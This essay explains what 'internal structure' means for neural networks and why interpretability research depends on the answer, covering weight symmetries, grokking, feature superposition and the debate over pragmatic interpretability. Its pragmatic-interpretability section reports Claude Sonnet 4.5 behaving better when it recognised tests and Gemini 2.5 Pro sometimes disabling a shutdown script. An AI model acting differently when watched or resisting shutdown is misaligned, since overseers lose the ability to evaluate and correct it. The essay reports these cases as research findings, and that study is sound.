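# What counts as internal structure in a neural network, and why interpretability depends on the answer

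## Weights, activations and the function a network computes

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure sets by fitting them to examples. Such networks recognise images, translate text and underlie today's chatbots. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network takes from input to output, and a person reading the numbers, of which a large language model has many billions, can make no sense of them. Interpretability research tries to explain how what is inside a network determines what the network does. Researchers in the field use "internal structure" to mean whatever explains why a network's inputs produce the outputs they do, beyond the record of those inputs and outputs, but they disagree about what that is.

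### Layers, activations and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias 1. For the inputs 3 and 4, the sum is 2·3 − 1·4 + 1 = 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron outputs 3. For the inputs 1 and 5, the sum is −2, so the neuron outputs 0, and people say it does not fire. A neuron's output on a particular input is its activation.

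Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input. If g is the list of activations in one layer, the next layer's activations are h = ReLU(Wg + b), where W is a table of weights and b is a list of biases. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. "The weights" of a network usually means all its adjustable numbers, including the biases. They stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

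The loss measures the average error between a network's outputs and the right answers over many examples. Training usually reduces it by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and adjusts them over many steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The list of these rates of change is called the gradient. In its basic form, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, not on how the network computes them.

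The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. Generalisation is how the network behaves on inputs it did not train on, including inputs from a different distribution. Low loss on the training examples does not determine how a network generalises. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Zach Furman, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a small network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on roughly 30% of the possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but did no better than chance on the rest. After much longer training it got the rest right too, although its training loss had already been near the minimum for a long time. More generally, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) says that networks with equal performance on the training set can compute their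 outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently.

### Transformers

Language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its characteristic component is the attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into proportions, and adds a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by those proportions. Most transformers alternate layers of attention heads with ordinary layers of neurons. The usual training task is next-token prediction. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when the actual next token had a low probability.

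In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different whole numbers between 0 and 50. Each input is the unsorted list, then a separator, then the same numbers in order, and the loss counts only the predictions after the separator. With three numbers, for example, the network would read 8, 3, 5 and the separator, and have to produce 3, then 5, then 8. An idealised sorting head attends most strongly to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copies that number to the output.

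### Many settings of the weights, one function

The input-output map of a network is the function it computes, regardless of how it computes it. For the list sorter, it is the complete table of inputs and their predictions. Changing the weights usually changes this table, and the parameter-function map describes that dependence. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines it as the map that sends each setting θ of the weights to the function f_θ that the network then computes. The parameter-function map therefore takes a whole set of weights as input, rather than a list or an image, and returns an input-output map.

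The parameter-function map is many-to-one, and a single neuron is enough to show it. Take

f(x) = a · ReLU(bx),

with one incoming weight b and one outgoing weight a. At (a, b) = (2, 3) the function is 2 · ReLU(3x), which equals 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. At (a, b) = (6, 1) it is 6 · ReLU(x), which is the same function. Any two positive numbers whose product is 6 would do as well, so a whole curve of weight settings leads to one input-output map. The reason is that ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for every positive c. Multiplying what comes into a neuron by c and dividing what goes out by c therefore changes nothing downstream.

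Swapping neurons within a layer also changes the list of weights without changing the function. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes 2 · ReLU(x) + 5 · ReLU(x − 1). If the two neurons are swapped, each keeping its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, the sum has the same two terms in the other order. A layer of d neurons has d! (d factorial) orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

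A third kind of redundancy comes from neurons that never fire. The neuron ReLU(0 · x − 1) outputs 0 for every x, so its outgoing weight can take any value, and deleting the neuron does not change the network's input-output map. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a neuron ReLU(ax + b) with (a, b) set to (0, 0) or (0, −1). Both settings produce the constant function 0, but no rescaling or reordering turns one into the other.

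Some neurons output 0 on all the training inputs but not on all possible inputs. For example, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0 for every x between 0 and 1. If all the training inputs lie in that range, two networks that differ only in this neuron's outgoing weight give the same output on all of them, but different outputs at x = 12, where the neuron outputs 2. Whether two settings of the weights give "the same function" therefore depends on which inputs count. Zhao and colleagues distinguish transformations that preserve the output on all inputs from those that preserve it only on particular data.

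*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that, among transformations of a ReLU network's whole weight space that meet a strong smoothness condition, only positive rescaling, reordering and combinations of the two never change the function. The theorem covers only transformations that work at every setting of the weights, so it excludes the extra freedom that exists at some settings because certain neurons never fire. A network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output has 2,001 weights, counting a bias for every neuron. Each hidden neuron has one free scaling factor, so rescaling accounts for 80 of those 2,001 dimensions and leaves 1,921. The neurons within the two hidden layers can be ordered in about 7 × 10⁹⁵ ways.

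Rescaling in this form depends on ReLU. A network that uses the smooth function tanh lacks this symmetry, but flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Zhao and colleagues work out the redundancies in transformers. An attention head scores tokens by multiplying its query and key weight matrices together, so a matching change to one matrix can cancel any invertible change to the other. The heads in a layer can also be swapped, just as neurons can. The general name for directions in which the weights can move without changing the function is degeneracy, which has its own mathematical theory.

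Some functions also occupy vastly more of the weight space than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on the 40-by-40 architecture just described, with seven inputs that were each 0 or 1. Seven such inputs allow 128 different input strings, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions with a yes-or-no output. They drew weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. If every function had been equally likely, even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely. Instead, some functions appeared repeatedly, and a curve that fitted the counts well implied probabilities spanning about 39 orders of magnitude. That range is an extrapolation, since no sample of this size could contain the rarest functions, but the repeats were observed directly.

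### A function is not an algorithm

Ordinary programming also has many-to-one maps of this sort, since different programs often compute the same function. Mergesort and quicksort, for example, both sort lists. Mergesort cuts a list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front elements. Quicksort picks one element as a pivot, puts smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side the same way. Given the list 5, 8, 3, 1, mergesort sorts the halves into 5, 8 and 1, 3 and then merges them. Quicksort, with the first element as pivot, puts 3 and 1 to the left of the 5 and 8 to its right, then puts the 3 and the 1 in order. Both produce 1, 3, 5, 8. They agree on every other list too, so it is impossible to tell from the sorted lists alone which method produced them.

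A function assigns an output to each input, and an algorithm is a procedure for computing that output. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, places algorithms between programs and functions, and defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that are "essentially" the same. The strictest reading of "essentially" makes every program its own algorithm, while the loosest groups together all programs that compute the same function, so that mergesort and quicksort are the same algorithm. Yanofsky chooses a definition between these and admits that where to draw the line is subjective.

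Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, go further and argue that no precise rule for grouping programs captures the intuitive idea. They again use quicksort as an example. A common refinement uses the median of three elements as the pivot instead of the first element, and most programmers would still call the result quicksort. Using five or seven elements hardly matters either. But if the number grows until it includes the entire list, finding the first pivot is practically as much work as sorting, and the result can hardly be called quicksort, though no single increase made the difference. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone short of memory will distinguish between programs that a mathematician interested in the underlying idea treats as the same algorithm. Their argument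 covers only simple programs with an exactly specified meaning, but the problem is unlikely to be easier for neural networks, which have no list of instructions to compare.

The distinction carries over to networks. Suppose the task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. One network could store all the answers in a table, and another could use trigonometry, treating each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles. The network in Furman's account learned a method of the second kind. Both networks would give the same output for every input, but as *Deep learning as program synthesis* says, most people would still want to say that the two had learned different things.

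### Three levels of description

A network can therefore be described at three levels. The full list of weights includes every detail, so (2, 3) and (6, 1) count as different networks, as does every reordering of the neurons. The input-output map omits these differences, but it also omits whether the network uses a stored table or a trigonometric method. An intermediate description keeps some of the detail in the weights and drops the rest. Furman describes these levels as parameters, an "effective program" and the function, and concedes that it is far from obvious how to define the effective program precisely.

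Urdshals and Urdshals give a small example of a description between a list of weights and an input-output map. In one of their networks trained to sort numbers, each of the two heads copied different ranges of numbers. In another, one head copied the entire range while the other counteracted the copying. These descriptions are much shorter than a list of weights and, unlike an input-output map, they describe the inside of the network.

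Removing the redundancies of rescaling, reordering and silent neurons from the weights gives a plausible middle level, but it discards differences that can affect training. Furman points out that two settings of the weights with the same function have the same loss but can have different gradients, so that further training changes them differently. For example, suppose both versions of the one-neuron network, (2, 3) and (6, 1), train on a single new example with input x = 1 and target output 7, with squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. Both start with the output 6. One step of gradient descent takes the first to (2.06, 3.04), with output 6.26, and the second to (6.02, 1.12), with output 6.74. The difference between the two versions therefore matters for explaining how a network will learn, though not for explaining what a finished network does.

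Removing the redundancies would shorten the description only slightly, from 2,001 numbers to 1,921 in the example above, and would make it no easier to understand. Many other descriptions lie between this one and the input-output map, such as the variables a network represents, the steps it carries out, and the parts it divides into. The remaining question is which of these is the internal structure.

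## Why the question of what counts as structure comes first

Anyone who reports finding structure inside a network has already decided, perhaps without saying so, what counts as structure. There is an argument that researchers should make this decision first, and openly. It has four premises:

1. Interpretability aims to explain how internal structure determines a network's input-output map and its generalisation.
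2. A network's outputs on the inputs that people have tested do not fix its internal structure.
3. The full list of weights fixes the input-output map but explains nothing.
4. Different notions of structure give different verdicts on the same network.

If all four premises are true, nobody can say whether a claimed finding is correct until they have chosen a notion of structure to judge it by. But some of the premises are less secure than others, and given the objections to it, the argument supports only a weaker conclusion.

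### What an explanation has to cover

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research into the mechanisms behind generalisation. It defines understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) adds that the explanations should be causal and falsifiable. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The claim that a network contains a certain circuit (a set of components and connections that together carry out one computation) explains nothing if every observation would fit it.

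Predicting a network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs is hard because training leaves much of that behaviour undetermined, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call underspecification. They hold that networks generalise differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ, but this view is hard to assess without a notion of structure. For example, changing the outgoing weight of a neuron that is inactive on all the training inputs can change how the network generalises, but whether it also changes the network's algorithm depends on what counts as an algorithm.

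### Two ways of adding modulo 113

The best-known evidence that a network's outputs do not determine its structure comes from a small network that learned to add modulo 113 long after it had fitted its training pairs. Power and colleagues discovered this delayed learning, now called grokking, in 2022. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer that had learned modular addition this way.

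Its training set held about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. The training loss does not constrain the answers to the other 8,940 or so, each of which could be any number from 0 to 112. The number of complete addition tables that agree with the training pairs therefore has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of those tables is correct.

The late network computes the correct table by trigonometry. Write P for 113 and choose a whole number k, the frequency. The first layer turns a number a into the pair

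cos(2πka/P), sin(2πka/P),

which is a point on a circle, and does the same with b. The middle layers then combine the two points by means of the identities

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v,

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v,

which give the point for a + b. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.

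Suppose the numbers are 100 and 50. Their sum is 150, so the right answer modulo 113 is 37. At frequency 1, 37 scores 1 and 38 scores 0.998, which hardly separates them. At frequency 40, 37 scores 1 and 38 scores −0.61. Adding the two frequencies gives 2 for 37 and 0.39 for 38. The real network uses a small set of frequencies, and for wrong answers the cosines largely cancel. Nanda and colleagues found the circular coordinates in the weights and confirmed the account by removing parts of the mechanism and observing the effects.

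Earlier in training, the network answered the training pairs just as well, but its weights showed little of this organisation. Its failure on new pairs suggests that it stored the answers in something like a table spread across the weights, though this is much less certain than the description of the trigonometric method.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, look more closely at the period in between. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97. It got at least 99% of its training examples right in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-out examples stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000. The regular patterns that the neurons and attention heads showed at the end were already visible, in blurred and partial form, well before the held-out accuracy rose, so anyone watching only the accuracy scores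 would have missed that the network was still learning.

A sceptic could still argue that structure is just a stand-in for the part of the input-output map that nobody has tested yet. The memorising network and the trigonometric one differ on the held-out pairs, so testing more inputs would have distinguished them, and with only 12,769 inputs it would be easy to test them all.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

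In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) answer the sceptic with networks whose complete behaviour fits in one picture. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces an image that shows its whole input-output map at that resolution. Colouring each pixel by a hidden neuron's activation there likewise shows everything that neuron does.

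Kumar and colleagues took one of their networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images at a time and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the networks that generated those images, changing their weights and sometimes adding neurons and connections. Nobody set a target image, and one line of descent produced a skull. The researchers rewrote the skull network as ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The resulting picture is effectively identical to the original.

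The hidden neurons of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Some neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the neurons form a patchwork of fine detail that barely resembles a skull, and symmetry appears only in the output layer, after 12 layers of computation.

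Kumar and colleagues also changed single weights and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight only distorted the image. They printed the examples that showed each network at its best and published the full set so that readers could check the selection.

The gradient-trained network may contain symmetric features in combinations of neurons, which pictures of single neurons would miss. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They redrew the activations along the directions in which they vary most, and they moved the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how anyone describes the activations. The gradient-trained skull still broke up, while the evolved one still changed in orderly ways. These results make hidden symmetric features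 less likely, but they do not rule out a more complicated code.

The networks are tiny, and Kumar and colleagues analysed only three images in depth. The comparison cannot show which part of the Picbreeder process produced the tidier network, because that process differed from gradient descent in several ways at once. These limits don't weaken the point at issue, which needs only one pair of networks with the same outputs and different internals, but they do limit any conclusion about large language models. For those models, Kumar and colleagues rely on hints from behaviour. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong in three out of three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for the two sums are only one possible explanation.

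Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull comparison, have since changed the inside of such a network on purpose. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activations, and rewarded the first for activations that were easy to reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly produced nearly the same picture as one trained without the reward, but its hidden neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely.

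An explanation of a network should cover both what it outputs and what would happen if someone changed it, for example by training it further or editing its weights to remove an unwanted behaviour. The two skull networks draw the same picture but respond very differently to changes, so it matters how each is organised.

### What is wrong with the full list of weights

If outputs are not enough, one could go to the other extreme and treat the weights themselves as the structure, which would leave nothing out. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient of a network, a level of access that hardly any other science can match. They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than to anything hidden. They also remark that a map as detailed as the world would be as large as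 the world, and so of little use.

That remark is persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding. Anyone with the weights can predict a network's behaviour on any input perfectly by running it, so understanding must involve more than prediction. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the network, or cover many networks at once, or let us predict in advance how the network will behave on a whole class of inputs.

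"Explains nothing" is also too strong. In a network with one neuron, the weights 2 and 3 explain why it computes 6x for positive x. The premise becomes true as networks grow, and it is true of any network people want to interpret in practice.

### How the verdict depends on the notion

Researchers disagree about which of the many candidates between a network's weights and its outputs count as structure. The word "feature" alone covers several of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists researchers who use it for a single neuron, for a direction in the space of activations (a weighted combination of neurons), and for a node in a circuit. According to the paper, this ambiguity reflects a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

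What researchers count as structure affects their results. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect several cases in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. One concerns sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a large vocabulary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When researchers train several of these independently, the individual features can differ from run to run while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. The analysis then replicates only if structure means the subspaces rather than the individual features. In other studies, the components that carried out a task changed during training while the algorithm stayed fairly constant, so whether those networks kept their structure depends on which of the two counts as structure.

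Even the simple claim that a network represents a property is ambiguous. It can mean that the property can be read from the network's activations, or that the network uses it. Researchers often test the claim with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encoded linguistic properties their task did not require, and a study in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour.

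Furman asks what makes a reported circuit a discovery and not just a pattern that researchers liked. Computer science has not settled this even for ordinary programs. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study Turing machines, idealised computers that follow an explicit table of rules. They claim that a certain geometry reflects the internal structure of such a machine. They would like to check this claim against an accepted definition, but report that there is "no general formal definition of 'internal structure' of programs". Their evidence is instead a set of worked examples, in which they take a program with some visible organisation and look for the same organisation in the geometry.

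Different verdicts can both be true of one network, since its components can change while its algorithm stays the same. The verdicts conflict only when two researchers both write "structure" and mean different things. The premise is therefore a reason for researchers to say which notion they are using, but it does not show that only one notion can be right.

### Measuring first and defining later

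The history of science seems to count against this argument. Fahrenheit and Celsius published their temperature scales in the first half of the eighteenth century, but Kelvin did not propose an absolute scale based on the theory of heat until 1848. Mendel published his results on peas in 1866, and geneticists were mapping genes on chromosomes in the 1910s, decades before anybody knew the structure of DNA. Simon and colleagues mention steam engines, which came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it. These sciences would not have got far if they had waited for definitions. In interpretability, Sharkey and colleagues admit that satisfying formal definitions of a feature are elusive, but think that even confused concepts can be useful in practice.

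The history is right, but the early investigators did have working notions that evidence could contradict. Thermometer makers assumed that a fluid expands evenly with temperature. Thermometers with different fluids, set to agree at two fixed points, disagreed in between, so the assumption could hold for at most one of the fluids. Mendel assumed that traits depend on units that pass whole from parent to offspring. This predicts ratios, such as three to one, that a count of plants can contradict.

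Interpretability methods can give conflicting results, much as those thermometers did. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another to find out which ones matter. Hu and colleagues note that the answer can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use. They also cite methods that produce convincing pictures of what a network responds to, even though the pictures are only weakly connected to its computation.

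Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty in studying zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its singing immediately, but destroying the region disrupts singing only temporarily. The brief silencing also disturbs other regions downstream, so the two experiments measure different things. Researchers can't settle whether the bird needs the region to sing by collecting more data of either kind until they define "need". Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a neural network, later components can partly compensate, and how much they compensate varies from input to input.

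Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice of explanatory object, such as a single neuron or a pattern across a population, as a hypothesis that experiments can revise. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one kind of input should test whether the rest of the population can still carry out the computation without it. If the finding is a pattern across the population, the researcher should test whether a few neurons would be enough. The results may lead the researcher to choose a different object, and so to revise what counts as structure.

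Given that correction, the field does not have to define structure before it does any experiments. But researchers should still state a provisional notion of structure before they score a result, and say what would count against it. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the method failed or the network lacks the structure they were looking for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives a similar reason for spelling out assumptions, which is to separate "real empirical roadblocks from mere artifacts of explanatory schemes".

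### Judging methods by their usefulness

Others would drop the question of structure and ask instead whether a method works. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's statement, recommends choosing a concrete goal for AI safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. Nanda, who leads the team and had earlier reverse-engineered the modular-addition network, defended the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

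The team's main example is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately a few active features could reconstruct a network's activations. Looking back, the team could not say what it meant for the reconstruction error to shrink without reaching zero. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on these features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team cut back the work, but still considers the method useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

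Its leading example of success comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. A sparse autoencoder did no better than this simple technique. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team resolved this without looking inside the network. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and when they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

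The pragmatists are right about claims that concern behaviour, because a researcher needs no notion of structure to show that a prompt stops a model from resisting shutdown. The Sonnet case is less clear. Subtracting the direction made misaligned behaviour more common. This could be because the model no longer recognised the test, or because the change damaged whatever normally makes it behave well. Only the first explanation would mean that 8% is closer to the rate outside tests, and choosing between the two requires a claim about what the direction does inside the model.

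The DeepMind team's complaint about reconstruction error is also close to the argument it is supposed to replace. The team could reduce the error but had no account of what the error was evidence for. Practical tasks gave it one kind of account, and a notion of structure would give another. The team allows for this in its statement, where it accepts as a task any falsifiable prediction that follows from a hypothesis about the model. It also praises a game in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. But it warns that a stand-in task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly and miss real deception.

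Replies to the statement have mostly defended understanding as a goal. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and cites progress towards simpler circuits that match the network faithfully. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position, agreeing with the pragmatists that research must be tested against actual behaviour and data. A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, warns that a field which measures understanding and practical effect separately will end up measuring only practical effect. Its example is a method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. The method's developers concede that the description may include structure that is not there. Detecting this error requires knowing what it would mean for the structure to be there.

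We can therefore rely on usefulness instead of a notion of structure when we can observe the outcome. This doesn't work in the cases where people most want to look inside a model, such as when it behaves well in every test and they want to know why.

### Several notions and no true one

The most philosophical objection is that a network has no single internal structure, so it makes no sense to insist on finding it first. Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" makes this view precise, and Freeborn (2026) adopts Dennett's version in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On this account, a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing and supports predictions clearly better than chance.

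Many patterns can pass this test at once. For example, a string of 1,000 digits might alternate between 0 and 1 except in ten places. The description "it alternates" is short and right about 99% of the time, while "it alternates except in these ten places" is longer but always right. Both describe a real pattern, and which is better depends on whether the reader cares more about brevity or about the exceptions. Similarly, Blass and colleagues concluded that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison.

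In a 2017 study, Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor, while it ran Atari games. They recorded the activity of individual transistors and disabled them to see what happened to the games. These methods did not reveal how the chip works, although engineers understand it completely. Trying to find the transistors responsible for a particular game was especially unhelpful, because one transistor may take part in keeping the score, drawing a figure and playing a sound. No single transistor corresponds to a subroutine or variable in the program.

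Furman takes the study as a warning against concluding from messy-looking neurons that a network has no structure, since the researcher may be looking at the wrong level. That is fair, but a researcher could use the same reasoning to excuse any failure to find structure. The chip's design documents and source code prove that its structure exists. A trained network comes with neither, so the claim that its structure is at another level remains a guess until someone finds that level and shows that it predicts something.

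The chip also shows that several notions of structure can be legitimate, though not every notion is. An engineer repairing the hardware needs a description of the transistors, a programmer needs a description of the subroutines, and both descriptions are correct. But the claim that a certain transistor is "the one for" a certain game describes the chip poorly at either level.

Some of what researchers find may come from their methods more than from the network. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one. A method meant to recover a network's basic units should not depend so much on which text researchers use. It is unclear whether interpretability researchers think they are discovering structure or constructing it. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy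 and Machine Learning*, classified three of five influential papers as treating structure as a construction and none as treating it as existing independently. But five papers, all classified by one person, are weak evidence about a whole field.

If the pluralist is right that there are several kinds of structure, we can no longer assume that the question of what counts as structure has one correct answer. But researchers then have more reason to say which kind they mean, because two of them could otherwise use the same word for different things. Once they have named a kind, whether a network has it is a question of fact. Under Freeborn's two criteria, for example, people may choose between short descriptions and accurate ones, but their choice doesn't affect whether a given description predicts better than chance.

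### What a notion of structure should do

If several notions of structure are legitimate, we need a way to rule out the bad ones. The cases and objections so far suggest five conditions that a legitimate notion should meet.

**It must be possible for a network to lack the structure.** This follows from Furman's question about discoveries and from the falsifiability that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require. If every network counts as containing a sorting algorithm, even one with random weights, then finding that algorithm tells us nothing about the networks that do sort. This is a real danger, since some results show that a single network can fit many different algorithms. A sensible precaution is to apply any new method to an untrained network and see whether it finds structure there too.

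**A notion of structure must respond to differences in mechanism.** The two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compare have the same input-output map, so a notion that depends only on the map cannot separate them. Murfet and Troiani show that such cases can be separated in principle. In their setting, two algorithms that make the same predictions can have different geometries, and Bayesian inference can favour one over the other.

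Relabelling a network's parts must not change what counts as its structure. Zhao and colleagues' work on symmetry motivates this condition: swapping two neurons along with their weights changes the list of weights but nothing of interest. Rescaling needs more care, because the one-neuron networks (2, 3) and (6, 1) compute the same function but learn differently from the next example. A notion of structure should treat them as the same if it is meant to explain a finished network, but may have to distinguish them if it is meant to explain training. Swapping neurons doesn't raise this problem, because gradient descent works the same way for every ordering. A related question for programs is how much a program's description depends on the machine that runs it.

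**People must be able to measure structure.** Hu and colleagues base every other step of their method on measurement, because each inference depends on the choices made in measuring. A good measurement should give similar answers when an arbitrary setting changes, such as the random seed or the way of corrupting the inputs. It should also be feasible on networks as large as the ones people use. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues found that mathematical theories of generalisation, including singular learning theory, had not yet produced quantities that interpretability researchers could easily use.

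**It must help to predict generalisation.** The reason for this requirement is Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' view of where differences in generalisation come from. Sheppard and colleagues rewarded a transformer for having activations that were easy to compress, in addition to the usual penalty on large weights. It reached 99% accuracy on held-out division problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps (the median over eight runs), not counting the computation needed to train the method's second network. This suggests that regularity inside a network is connected to generalisation, but it doesn't show that regularity can be used to predict generalisation. A direct test would measure the proposed structure in several networks with equal training loss, then predict which will do well on new inputs before anyone runs them.

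The first and last conditions rule out notions of structure that merely sound good. The second and third are in tension, since the full list of weights meets only the second and the input-output map meets only the third. Most of the difficulty is in finding a notion that meets both.

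## Structure as the variables a network represents

The most widely used description at a level between the weights and the input-output map is a list of features, the variables a network represents in its activations. On this view, the features are the network's internal structure. A language model might have one feature for whether the text is in Arabic and another for whether the current noun is plural. People can read such a list, and it stays the same when two neurons swap places.

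Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions of a feature. Counting every function of the input as a feature is too broad, because it treats "cat plus car" as no less a feature than "cat" or "car". Counting only properties that people understand is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on chemistry nobody has noticed. They lean towards a third definition, that a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because it defines one network's features by what a larger network would do.

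### Direction, number and meaning

Discussions of features often run three claims together. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions in activation space. The activations of a layer with n neurons are a point in n-dimensional space. If features with directions W₁, W₂ and so on have the values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activations are

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

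The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. The list for "king" minus the list for "man" plus the list for "woman" roughly equals the list for "queen".

The superposition hypothesis is that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. Monosemanticity is the further claim that each feature has a single meaning that people can state.

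None of these implies the others. Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a variable that counts the passes through a loop. It could have its own direction and a clear job but correspond to nothing in the network's input or output text. A feature can have an obvious meaning, such as the day of the week, but need more than one direction.

### Three features in a plane

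Superposition sounds impossible, but three features in two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Give them directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The inner product of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For W₁ and W₂ it is 1·(−0.5) + 0·0.87 = −0.5, and it is the same for the other two pairs. The network reads a feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction and applying ReLU.

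Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 1. The activations are (1, 0), and the three inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero, so the network recovers 1, 0, 0 exactly. If the first two features both have value 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the outputs after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. If all three features have value 1, their directions cancel and all three outputs are 0.

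The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 99% of the inputs with an active feature have only one.

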